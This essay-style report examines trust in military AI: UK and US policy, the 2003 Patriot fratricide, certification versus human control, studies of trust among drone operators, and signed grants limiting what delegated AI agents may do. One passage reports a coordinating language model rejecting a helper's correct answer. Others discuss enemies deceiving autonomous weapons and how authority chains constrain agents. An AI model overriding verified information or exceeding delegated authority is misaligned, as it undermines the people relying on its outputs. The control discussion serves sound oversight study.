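Britain's main policy, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, covers military AI in general. Its cover note cites the need to assure leaders, staff, Parliament and the public that the armed forces are adopting AI safely and responsibly. According to AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, the ministry must follow national and international law and five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability.

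JSP 936 also requires people who work with AI systems to be "suitably qualified and experienced", so that they understand the systems' behaviour and limits. *Principles into Practice*, a British training card, connects this rule with trust in autonomous weapons. The rule makes British policy depend a little less on certificates, because a qualified operator should be able to recognise when an approval does not fit the mission.

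The policy seems to have changed little since. Version 1.1 dates from November 2024, and a 2025 Ministry of Defence report still called Part 1 the principal framework for adopting AI. According to UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*, each major organisation in the ministry has now appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance. A British commander with doubts therefore has a named person to ask, though that person may know more about the rules than about the aircraft. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises an analysis that found eight areas of difficulty in applying the rules, including managing the evidence and how people interact with AI.

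### How the Patriot crews came to trust the wrong answer

The Patriot air-defence system was a mature, officially approved weapon when it shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in 2003. The Tornado case shows how many people's work contributed to one decision to fire.

The British board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found that the battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The computer based its classification partly on the aircraft's flight path and partly on its failure to answer an electronic identification signal. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have matched the threat from Iraq. The Tornado met them as it descended towards its base, and its transponder, which should have answered the signal, had probably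 lost power with no warning to the airmen.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with a focus on generic threats instead of false alarms. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had little information about what else was in the air. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

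The crew were therefore relying on the engineers who had set the criteria, the trainers who had taught them to trust the result, and the British technicians who maintained the Tornado's transponder. They could not check any of this in a minute. They also could not tell from the system's approval that the criteria were too broad for this war.

In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot's identification equipment had performed poorly in the Iraq war, as it had in earlier exercises. The system operated largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

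Those numbers help to explain which assumption failed. Suppose the computer mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would be false. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be false. The actual number of false alarms would depend on how many flights came within range of a battery. But the same computer, with the same error rate, could deserve a crew's trust in one war and not in another, and tests made up mostly of missile attacks would not show the difference.

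The task force recommended better identification equipment, a fuller picture of the airspace for crews, and more operator control over the system. More control helps only if the operators have information that the computer lacks. A crew with the same training, the same display and the same minute to decide would often make the same mistake under manual control.

The case also raises doubts about the exemptions in the current American directive. A battery that defends a base against missiles under a crew's supervision seems to be exactly what officials meant to exempt from senior review. They presumably reasoned that such weapons are familiar and that a person can step in, but both were true of the Patriot in this case.

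### Certification in place of control

Many campaigners want a treaty to keep weapons under "meaningful human control". Mary Cummings, a professor of robotics and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks they are asking for the wrong thing. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she proposes meaningful human certification instead. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. "Meaningful human control" has no settled meaning. It could mean launching a weapon from 4,000 miles away, or watching it until impact with a chance to abort.
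2. People make poor decisions under time pressure. In 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board.
3. The most meaningful human decisions come earlier, when people choose which targets to attack and under what conditions.
4. If a weapon identifies targets itself, people also need to know whether it does so better than a human would in similar circumstances.
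5. Therefore a person should certify the target and the conditions, and the armed forces and manufacturers should certify the weapon, before anyone uses it.

Cummings thinks some weapons already pass. A Tomahawk cruise missile can hit a fixed, well-mapped building from over 1,000 miles away more accurately than a pilot can. But she thought in 2019 that no weapon relying on machine learning to find moving or unexpected targets came close to passing. If one ever proved better than people, she argues, armed forces would be obliged to use it. She also wants to end American manufacturers' legal protection for battlefield accidents their weapons cause, which would give them a strong reason to certify their weapons honestly.

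The Patriot case supports part of this. The crew formally controlled the decision to fire, but that did very little good. The certification had also failed, because nobody earlier in the process had matched its criteria to the conditions of the war. Moving the human decision earlier gives people more time to think, but they know less about the situation in which the weapon will act.

The main reply available to defenders of human control is that a person who certifies an aircraft in May cannot know that the enemy will put a radar on a hospital roof in June. Cummings can answer that the certificate should state its conditions, such as no attacks near hospitals. But then somebody has to check that the conditions hold on the day of an attack, and that check is a form of human control. The two proposals are therefore more similar than they sound, and differ mostly in how much a person has to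 know about each attack.

Cummings also concedes, more damagingly for the proposal, that engineers do not know how to test these systems for possible errors or predict when a vision program will misidentify something. Her examples include a program that could recognise road vehicles in normal poses but not in unusual ones, such as a bus on its side. Vision software has improved a great deal since 2019, so these particular failures are weak evidence about current systems, but the testing problem does not depend on them. A program that now recognises overturned buses may still fail on something no tester thought to include, so whoever certifies it could be vouching for reliability that no one has established.

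It also matters who certifies the weapon. Cummings wants international standards, but nobody has written them yet. Until they exist, the company selling the weapon and the military service that wants it would certify it. Human Rights Watch asks for national laws and a new treaty that would prohibit some uses and regulate others, and certification by interested parties would be a poor substitute for either.

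### The Minab school and the September hearing

A weapon can do what its operators ask and still hit the wrong place. In May 1999 an American bomb struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 other people. Cummings recounts that the intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away. The Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the officials who reviewed them missed the error. The airmen had good reason to trust the target because so many people had already handled it.

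The deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, during the 2026 war increased public concern about the Pentagon's use of AI in targeting. Just Security notes that in the same war AI was already automating or advising on steps before and after weapons were fired. But this doesn't show that AI chose the school. An old map, a mistyped coordinate or a missile that went off course could produce the same result. To blame AI, investigators would have to show that software contributed to the selection of this target and introduced the error. If it only passed on an error from a human-made database, the fault would lie mainly with the people who kept the database and those who failed to check it.

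When Congress took up AI targeting on September 16, witnesses doubted whether human approval was enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Their concern does not depend on what happened at Minab. If software proposes 60 targets an hour and an analyst needs ten minutes to verify each one, checking them all would take ten analysts. Two analysts could check only 12 an hour, and if they approved the other 48 unchecked, the records would still list all 60 as approved by a person.

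A pilot further along the chain would see no difference between those approvals. Adding a field to the record for what the analyst looked at, and for how long, would take little work and make the approval more informative. It would also show which units had too few analysts to keep up with the software.

### A maker that declined to vouch

Approving offices depend heavily on what manufacturers tell them about their products. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Liang reports that the AI company Anthropic then rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions.

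Both sides explained their positions publicly in late February. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the leading AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, although such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

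These statements are close on the weapons themselves but conflict over who should decide. The Pentagon has a serious argument for its position, which is that a pilot in the middle of a mission needs to know that no supplier can switch off the software. The White House made this official policy in June, when it ordered agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system the armed forces depend on. Another argument is that elected governments, unlike companies, answer to voters for how they fight.

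Anthropic's refusal is still evidence about the product. Companies usually have a commercial reason to overstate what their products can do, so an admission that loses a company business deserves some weight. It isn't proof, because a company may also want to protect its reputation or act on its own moral views, and it knows its model better than it knows the finished weapon that might contain it. The warning applied to the models of early 2026, so later ones need their own assessment.

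A contract can transfer the right to use a product, but not the evidence that it works. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" has agreed not to object to such use, but has not claimed that its model can distinguish a military radar from a civilian one. If the pilot's aircraft ran on such a model, the commander could not treat the contract as the maker's assurance that the aircraft was fit for the strike.

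The dispute may also affect what suppliers say in future. The June memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. A company could reasonably worry that a frank warning about reliability would look like obstruction. Officials could reduce this risk by requiring suppliers to disclose known weaknesses to the approving office, without giving them a veto over use.

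### Allies who cannot look inside

The men in the Tornado depended on an American battery whose software Britain did not control, and the battery's crew depended on a British transponder. Each side had its own inspectors and approvals, but neither side's approvals covered how the two machines would behave together.

As allies field autonomous weapons, commanders will more often have to rely on another country's testing and approval. An American commander can infer from British certification under JSP 936 that a British aircraft has met British standards, but not that it will recognise American vehicles or that its limits match American rules of engagement. The makers may refuse to show their software to a foreign government, and governments may classify their test results. Joint trials would help most, because each ally could watch the other's weapon without seeing its code. Where joint trials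 are impossible, commanders can keep the weapons apart by giving each country its own area, though they then lose some of the benefit of fighting together.

Host countries face a similar problem even if they take no part in the fighting. In a letter to Hegseth, US senator Gallego (2026) asked whether the Pentagon briefs allies when it fields autonomous weapons in their territory or moves them through it. He also raised the possibility that an enemy might trick an American weapon into killing local civilians to turn the host country against American bases. An ally therefore has to trust that a weapon will work correctly even when an enemy tries to deceive it, and a good record in peacetime exercises is weak evidence of that.

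Allies also need confidence in each other's intentions. A country might believe that a partner's aircraft finds radars perfectly and still object to which radars the partner chooses as targets. Sharing more test data would not remove that objection.

### Trustworthy for whom

*Trusting technology to wage war* makes a broader criticism of how governments talk about trust. It finds that British, American and Australian defence documents concentrate on making technology ethical and trustworthy, and leave aside whom the armed forces will use it against and why. It extends the work of Maja Zehfuss, who argues that talk of ethics has helped make war seem legitimate and has even made it more violent. On this view, talk of trust has a similar political use, because asking how to build a trustworthy weapon makes it seem settled that somebody should build it and that "we" will use it well.

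The approval process fits this description to some extent. Officials check the risk to people who are not targets, the legality of the weapon and the training of its operators. They do not ask whether the war is just, or whether the people living near the harbour have any reason to welcome the strike. Those questions are rightly left to presidents and legislatures, so a testing office's approval cannot answer them. When a minister calls a weapon "trusted", the public may take this as a judgment about the war, which the testers did not make.

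Zehfuss's claim that ethical language increases violence is harder to establish, because it depends on how the same governments would have fought without that language. They might have fought just as often with less accurate weapons. People who oppose a war still have reason to want its weapons tested. The critique is most convincing as a warning about an omission, and the three-place form of trust can help to correct it. For example, a description of the task "attack the radars along this coast" should include who lives there.

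### Rules between states

States that distrust each other's institutions could still agree on common rules. Talks on autonomous weapons began in 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, and the United Nations later called for a binding agreement by 2026. Just Security attributes the slow progress partly to disagreement over what an autonomous weapon is.

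According to Just Security, government experts have met annually since 2016, and in 2025 they were still discussing a draft text, including its definitions. States also disagree about whether any rules should be legally binding. The United States has generally preferred nonbinding measures, and Russia has opposed a binding treaty.

Any agreement will have to deal with verification. Ronald Reagan's motto for nuclear arms control was "trust but verify", and *Trusting technology to wage war* cites his explanation that he would sooner bet on American technology than on Soviet promises. That technology let the United States check Soviet compliance. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they cannot show whether an aircraft needs a person's approval before it attacks, and a software update could remove that requirement overnight. Outsiders could check rules about where and when states use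 autonomous weapons more easily than rules about human judgment. Checking the latter would depend on records of how each weapon selected its targets, and on whether states were willing to share them.

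## Experiments on how trust spreads between machines

People can trust a machine more or less than the evidence warrants, and one reason seems to be that they judge it by the machines around it. Psychologists call trust component-specific when people judge each machine separately, and system-wide when they judge several machines as one unit. If one of the pilot's four aircraft drifts out of formation on the way to the coast and then corrects itself, a pilot with component-specific trust loses some trust in that aircraft alone, while a pilot with system-wide trust loses some in all four. When an unreliable machine lowers people's trust in reliable ones, researchers call this the pull-down effect.

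Most of the experiments below measure how distrust spreads from one machine to another. Only a few measure how trust in a machine spreads from one person to the next, which matters more to the commander in the coastal strike.

### Gauges and drones in the laboratory

Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people track a moving target on a screen, as if flying a drone, while watching two gauges for faults. Each gauge had its own automated diagnostic aid. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, say that the aids in this experiment were 100, 85 or 75 per cent reliable and that participants could accept or ignore the advice. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into a single estimate of reliability for the whole system, rather than assess each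 aid separately.

Someone who averages a perfect aid with one that is right 75 per cent of the time will treat both as right 87.5 per cent of the time, and so trust the perfect aid too little and the faulty one too much. The term "pull-down effect" refers only to the loss of trust in the perfect aid, but with weapons, too much trust in the faulty one is probably more dangerous.

The faulty aid was half of this small system, so its effect might have been weaker in a larger one. Rice and Geels tested this in 2010 with four gauges, three of which had perfect aids. They also dropped the tracking task so people could focus on the gauges, and had the faulty aid miss faults instead of raising false alarms. The pull-down effect still appeared. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) also used four gauges, with aids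 that were 70 or 100 per cent reliable. People performed better when they had information and feedback about the aids, but how often they agreed with each aid still showed largely system-wide trust.

According to Rice and colleagues, a later study found the same pattern with eight gauges, only one of which could have a faulty aid. False alarms had a stronger effect than misses. If the same is true of weapons, a squadron that saw one aircraft attack a civilian radar would lose more trust in the other three than a squadron that saw one fly home without finding anything.

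Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, used a task closer to military work. 161 students supervised four simulated drones that flew to targets and labelled the vehicles there as enemy or friendly. The students could accept the label or look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds before deciding. In one version, all four drones were always right. In the other, three were always right and the fourth was right 70 per cent of the time.

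Students who had no information about the drones' accuracy trusted all four about equally, even when one was unreliable, and checked each drone's work about equally often. Shaw gave other students the accuracy figures beforehand and feedback after each response. These students' trust ratings matched the drones' real accuracy better, but the pull-down effect on their performance did not disappear. Shaw concludes that even perfect knowledge of a system's performance may not prevent the effect.

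The most recent result is similar. In *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, a master's thesis at Old Dominion University, Jackson (2026) had participants monitor two drones while managing an automated collision-avoidance aid. Jackson compared drones that were 60 and 90 per cent reliable, and compared false alarms with misses. A drone with low reliability made people trust and use a perfectly reliable one less.

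### When it makes sense to judge machines together

In these experiments, the researchers set each machine's error rate separately, so a mistake by one was no evidence about the others. Aircraft that run the same program can share a flaw, so a mistake by one is evidence about the rest. Suppose a pilot thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the fleet's software has a serious flaw. Each aircraft will get 30 per cent of its assignments wrong if the flaw exists and 2 per cent wrong if it doesn't, so the pilot should initially expect an error rate of 7.6 per cent. If one aircraft then fails its first assignment, the chance of a flaw rises to about 79 per cent, and the pilot should expect the other three to get about 24 per cent of their assignments wrong.

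The pilot would be right to trust all four aircraft less at that point. But this reason for distrust weakens as the other three build up a record of their own. If the flaw existed, the chance that they would complete 30 assignments without a mistake would be about 1 in 44,000. A pilot who still distrusted them after that would be making the same mistake as the participants in the laboratory. Shaw's informed students also had no such justification for distrust, because they knew that three of the drones were always right.

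Some of the evidence for the pull-down effect is hard to interpret. Rice and colleagues surveyed 94 people online. About half imagined a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, and the rest an ordinary flight. Those who imagined the mistake had less trust in the autopilot, flaps, landing gear and video screens as well as in the masks. A second survey of 120 people found that a faulty fuel warning light in a rental car lowered trust in its other devices, including the antilock brakes. Rice and colleagues see this as more evidence of a widespread effect. But a passenger who knows nothing else about an airline could sensibly take a false alarm as a sign of poor maintenance.

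Emotion seems to play a part too. How negatively people felt when automated devices fail was the only personal characteristic measured by Rice and colleagues that predicted how much trust they lost in the devices that had not failed. Age, income and knowledge of automation were among those that did not. These feelings accounted for 21 per cent of the variation in lost trust in the flight survey and 18 per cent in the car survey. They are unlikely to be a good guide to the state of an aircraft's landing gear, though this doesn't show that the loss of trust was unreasonable.

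In *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024) ran an online study of robot swarms in which varying shares of the robots broke down. People were less willing to rely on a swarm the more of its robots had broken down, even after the researchers allowed for how many targets it had found. They also thought it was worse at finding targets, which looks like a pull-down effect. Their reluctance to rely on the swarm may be more reasonable, because a swarm that has lost half its robots has fewer to spare on the next mission. Capiola and colleagues recommend displays that show both a swarm's performance and its health, so that people don't abandon a swarm that still works or over-trust one that is failing.

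### Thirteen fighter pilots in a simulator

Researchers had looked for the pull-down effect only in laboratories, according to Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory. He and his colleagues therefore tested thirteen experienced fighter pilots, some retired, in a realistic cockpit simulator. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes the results.

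*The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, a set of slides by Mator and Piper from when the study was under way, describes an experiment in which each pilot flew six missions with four uncrewed aircraft. In four of the missions, one aircraft made an error by lagging behind the formation, then corrected itself. If the pilot did not report the error within 20 seconds, an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. At the end of each mission, the pilot chose one of the four aircraft to strike a target on the ground. The pilots also rated their trust in the aircraft and how mentally demanding each one was.

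The faulty aircraft did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the other three. To test whether a mixed group would make the aircraft easier to tell apart, the researchers sometimes used four of one type and sometimes two "Snakes" and two "Lions". Mixing the types made no significant difference either.

The small sample alone could explain the result. In a simple before-and-after comparison, a study of thirteen people has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which psychologists would consider large. Having the pilots rate several aircraft over several missions probably made the study more sensitive, but it could still have missed a moderate pull-down effect. Lyons warned against relying on one study with a "pretty small sample size" and called for others to repeat it.

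The kind of error is another possible explanation. In the gauge experiments, the faulty aid was bad at the task people needed it for. The pilots saw an aircraft fall behind and catch up, and then had to choose an aircraft for a strike. They could reasonably think that one aircraft's poor formation flying has little to do with whether another can hit a target. The result might have been different if the faulty aircraft had attacked a friendly vehicle.

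Dolan attributes the pilots' separate trust in each aid to their expertise, which is plausible because they are used to flying with people and equipment of varying quality. But the experiment differed from earlier ones in both its participants and its realism, so either could explain the result. A better test would put students in the simulator and pilots in front of the gauges. If the pilots still kept their trust in the aids separate, expertise would be the likely reason.

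Even if pilots can judge each aircraft separately, doing so takes effort. They found the unreliable aircraft more mentally demanding than the reliable ones. People in Jackson's study and in Keller and Rice's also had other tasks to manage, which may have encouraged them to treat the machines as one. Distraction can't be the whole explanation, since the effect persisted when Rice and Geels removed the second task. Still, a pilot under fire will have less attention to spare than one in a simulator, and a commander at headquarters may not see the individual aircraft at all.

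### Whether trust ratings predict use

Researchers often measure trust by asking people to rate it, but ratings can be a poor guide to behaviour. In *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions, Reliance Intentions* (2021), Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues had 23 people work with simulated swarms of 256 robots, and paid them ten cents for every target found. One minute into each three-minute trial, between 5 and 50 per cent of the robots broke down. Participants could then change the swarm's direction once, at any time, and the researchers took a long wait as a sign of trust.

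People who considered a swarm trustworthy also tended to say they would rely on it, with a correlation of 0.35. But the correlation between what they said and how long they waited was close to zero, at −0.10. The breakdowns had no significant effect on ratings or waiting times. The pandemic had cut the study short, and Hamdan and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small. Waiting is also an ambiguous measure, because someone may leave a swarm alone out of trust, indecision or boredom.

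Other studies also found a gap between trust ratings and behaviour. In Shaw's study, information about accuracy changed students' trust ratings more than their performance. Lopez (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, found that giving each part of an automated system its own voice confined the loss of trust to the part that failed, but did not change how people used the system. Ratings cannot be assumed to match behaviour, though they did in Jackson's study, where participants both trusted the reliable drone less and used it less.

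The result about voices also suggests a risk that a company could protect a product's reputation by giving each part a different voice or name. People might then distrust only the part that made an error, even when all the parts share the same faulty software. The Snake and Lion labels had no such effect on the fighter pilots, but the pilots had seen only a mild error and may have had little reason to care which type made it.

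### Surveys of officers, cadets and air controllers

Surveys can reach more military personnel than simulators can, but they measure what people say about weapons that most of them have not used. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read about an imaginary war against a powerful enemy in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology, then rated their trust in it from "strong distrust" to "strong trust". Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the technology, such as its precision, its purpose and how many civilians died, to estimate how much each feature affects trust, even when an officer could not say.

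The table shows average trust for some of these features, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Feature | Lower trust | Higher trust |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Moderate: 0.59 | Maximum: 0.70 |
| Control | Fully autonomous: 0.59 | Shared with a person: 0.68 |
| Contribution to the mission | (lower levels) | High: 0.67 |
| Civilian deaths | Highest level: 0.47 | (lower levels) |

Civilian deaths mattered most to the officers. They were also especially wary of fully autonomous systems used for strikes, similar to the aircraft in the coastal strike. It made little difference whether the system operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or which other countries had adopted it.

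Regulation is the feature most relevant to second-hand trust. International regulation raised trust by 0.09 over no regulation, nearly as much as the 0.11 difference between moderate and maximum precision. American regulation raised it by about as much as international regulation did. The officers may have taken regulation as a sign that somebody competent had checked the system. But Lushenko suggests international oversight may also appeal to them because it spreads the blame if civilians die. In that case, a higher rating might mean the officers felt better protected without thinking the weapon any more reliable.

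In 2019, Galliott and Wyatt surveyed more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy for *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020). They described robots with four levels of autonomy and asked the trainees how willing they would be to deploy alongside them on a combat mission. Nearly everyone was willing or somewhat willing when a person controlled every function. The share fell to 51.7 per cent when the robot could make preprogrammed decisions about using force within a set area.

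At the highest level, where the robot met common definitions of a lethal autonomous weapon, only 13.2 per cent were fully willing to deploy with it. Galliott and Wyatt report that a majority would not, but their figures for each service suggest slightly under half. In the Navy, 41.9 per cent were unwilling or somewhat unwilling, compared with 48.2 per cent in the Army and 50 per cent in the Air Force, or about 47 per cent overall.

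The trainees' answers may not predict what they would do. Twenty-seven were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy even with a robot that a person fully controlled. Australian forces already use remotely operated gun turrets, which fit that description, and Galliott and Wyatt doubt that these trainees would refuse to serve in a unit that had them. Trainees may react to the word "robot" more than to the machine, and officers rarely get to choose their unit's equipment.

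In 2014 and early 2015, Macdonald and Schneider surveyed about 450 American air controllers and observers, who direct air strikes from the ground, and asked whether they would prefer crewed or uncrewed aircraft in various situations (*Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, 2018). According to Lushenko, their later work found that soldiers preferred crewed aircraft when troops were under fire. The uncrewed aircraft had remote pilots, so the findings don't measure trust in machines that choose their own targets.

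Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can do the mission, from trust, the willingness to use it for that mission. They could not find how much confidence it takes to produce trust. Controllers who had directed armed drones in combat were not more likely to prefer them by a statistically significant margin. Those who had worked with drones more than average preferred them slightly more often, but this could easily have been chance.

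The survey also covered controllers' contact with aircrews. Controllers had met a crewed aircraft's crew face to face before 12 per cent of missions, but a drone's crew before only 6 per cent. The share who preferred drones or had no preference doubled among those who had more contact than average with drone pilots. The increase was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.11), but it hints that people come to trust an aircraft through its pilot. However, the researchers did not assign anyone to meet a drone pilot, so units that already liked drones may have had more contact with their crews. The survey is also more than a decade old.

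### When another person's trust is the evidence

Few experiments directly test whether one person's trust in a machine passes to another. *Addressing the Spread of Trust and Distrust in Distributed Human-AI Teaming Constellations* notes that the spread of trust within and between teams of people and AI has received too little attention. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a related programme, In the Moment, on whether people will delegate difficult decisions, such as battlefield triage, to software that decides as a trusted person would. The programme concerns resemblance to a trusted person rather than the passing on of trust, since a machine could make the same choices as a good medic without any medic having vouched for it.

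The closest tests come from pairs of people working with two drones. In *TIP* (2023), Guo, Yang and Shi studied 15 pairs and modelled how each person's trust in a drone changed. The model includes direct experience, from working with the drone, and indirect experience, from learning how much a teammate trusts it. In the coastal strike, the commander has only indirect experience of the aircraft.

*Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025) tested whether the relationship between teammates affects how trust in drones passes between them. Its 64 participants worked in pairs, either as friends or as strangers, over 15 sessions of a simulated threat-detection task. Two drones of varying reliability made suggestions that participants could accept or reject. Trust in the drones passed between teammates in both kinds of pair. Friends trusted each other much more than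 strangers did, but trust in the drones did not pass between them significantly more.

This result counts against the idea that people weigh a recommendation simply by how much they trust the person who makes it, since friends should then have influenced each other more. Participants may not have assumed that a good friend was a good judge of drones. That would be sensible, and a commander might likewise give a popular pilot's opinion of an aircraft no extra weight. But the 64 participants made only 32 pairs, so the study could easily have missed a real difference between friends and strangers.

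Neither experiment tested recommendations from a commander, a handler or an approving office, and rank could matter a great deal. Lushenko cites research on people who trust AI "by proxy", after watching how others use it, and adds that military leaders shape whether their subordinates adopt new technology. If a colonel praises an aircraft and seems to expect agreement, a sergeant may say they trust it but privately keep checking its work.

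An experiment could test whether people's trust in an aircraft depends on the reputation of the pilot who vouches for it or on what the pilot knows about it. A respected pilot would vouch for two aircraft, one reliable and one not. Some participants would know that the pilot had watched both aircraft make many decisions, and others that the pilot had only read the manufacturer's brochure. If both groups launched the aircraft equally often, their trust would depend on the pilot's reputation. Recording how often participants checked each aircraft's choice of target would also show whether they trusted it or were only going along with the pilot out of politeness.

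## Machines that delegate to other machines

In the coastal strike, the coordinating program assigns a search to one of the aircraft, and no person reads the assignment before the aircraft acts on it. A sergeant might question a strange order, but no person is there to do so at this step. Any protection for the commander has to come from the software or from limits that people set beforehand.

### Whether one program can trust another

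If trust requires the possibility of betrayal, programs cannot trust each other. Engineers use the word more loosely. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, from Google DeepMind, defines trust as the delegator's degree of belief that another agent can do a task within stated limits and as the delegator intended. A coordinating program arguably meets this definition if it stores a reliability estimate of 0.93 for an aircraft and sends the aircraft only on missions that require less. A simpler program might accept any fitness report with a valid signature. It would store no such estimate and would keep accepting the aircraft's reports after ten false ones.

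Programs built on language models are harder to classify. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, had a coordinating model pass factual questions to copies of itself that could search the web. One coordinator requested a novel's publication year, received the correct answer, 2016, and rejected that answer because it seemed to remember 2022, even though its instructions had described the helper as a specialist in such questions. This looks like badly calibrated distrust, since only the helper had looked up the answer.

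Whether any of this counts as "trust" matters little to the commander compared with what makes the program accept an aircraft's report and how often it accepts a false one. Engineers can read a fixed rule and work out when it will fail, but they may have to test a learned model to find out which reports it accepts, and rewording a report may change the result.

### Signed grants of authority

Most security work on AI agents concerns fixed rules. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for any service that deals with an agent to verify that it is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action. The scheme uses three digital tokens. One identifies the person and another identifies the agent. The person signs the third, which links the other two and states what the agent may do, when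 the permission expires and where to check whether the person has withdrawn it. Anyone with the person's public key can check the signature and detect any change to the token.

Many agents now log in as the person they work for. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and recommends tokens that name both the person and the agent, so the record shows who acted and on whose behalf.

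An agent that passes on part of its task should also pass on only the authority that this part needs. If A₀ is the set of actions the commander has authorised, and A₁, A₂ and A₃ are what the pilot, the program and the aircraft may do, then

A₃ ⊆ A₂ ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀

Each giver can add restrictions but cannot remove any. In the coastal strike, this could work as follows:

1. The commander authorises the pilot to attack air-defence radars along the coast between 04:00 and 06:00, no closer than three kilometres to the harbour, with up to four missiles. The order allows the pilot to delegate.
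2. The pilot signs a grant to the program for the same area and hours, but for only two missiles.
3. The program signs a grant to one aircraft for the headland, from 04:20 to 04:50, with one missile.
4. Before the aircraft fires, its weapon controller checks every signature back to the commander, confirms that no grant is wider than the one above it, and compares the limits with its own clock and position.
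5. At 04:50 the aircraft's authority ends, even if it has lost contact with everyone.

If a fault led the program to send an aircraft to the harbour, the controller would reject the grant because it was wider than the program's own. The pilot could also revoke a grant early. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives a commercial example, in which Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. Her permission expires automatically, but she can withdraw it sooner if the agent misbehaves. She needs a working link to the agent to withdraw it, but the permission can expire without one because expiry requires only a clock.

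Even if no single grant exceeds the program's own authority, the grants together can. The program is allowed to use two missiles. If it granted each of the four aircraft the use of two, they could fire eight between them. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that addresses this problem in business transactions by reserving part of the overall limit before each transaction and then issuing a single-use credential. For aircraft, this would require a shared count, which jamming could interrupt. The program could instead divide the missiles among the aircraft before launch, but then an aircraft that found no radar would bring back a missile that another aircraft needed.

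The limits must also be in a form that a computer can check. South and colleagues consider plain-language instructions too ambiguous and too open to manipulation to be the only safeguard. They suggest that a language model translate the instructions into formal rules, which a person then reviews. An instruction like "Stay three kilometres from the harbour" is easy to translate, so a signed grant can enforce it. "Avoid disproportionate harm to civilians" is harder because it calls for a judgment about each strike, which the aircraft is left to make.

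### What a valid grant leaves open

Suppose the aircraft stays over the headland, keeps to its hours and destroys a civilian weather radar. Every signature is valid, so investigators can prove who authorised the flight, but the grants contain no evidence that the aircraft could tell a weather radar from a military one. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), which examines a public system for registering AI agents, draws the same distinction between identity and reputation. A digital identity establishes who an agent is but not how it behaves. An enemy could also make the aircraft misuse a genuine grant by deceiving its sensors.

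A valid grant also does not show that the program was fit to choose the aircraft. *Intelligent AI Delegation* points out that an agent may be able to do a task without knowing enough to judge who else can do it. It therefore suggests separate permissions for delegating, with an outside check on agents that are poor judges of others. This proposal turns Falcone and Castelfranchi's condition into an engineering requirement.

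The same paper proposes that when A cannot observe C, B should watch C and sign a report on C's work, while A checks whether B is good at watching. The pilot would rely on the program's signed report about the aircraft. The signature shows where the report came from, but the report's accuracy depends on what the program can detect. A program that shares the aircraft's image recogniser could confirm the aircraft's mistake.

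### Consent chain degradation

Narrowing prevents authority from growing as it passes along a chain. Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, is concerned that a person's permission can also lose its meaning. The paper is about robots in hospitals, homes and factories, and its argument runs roughly as follows:

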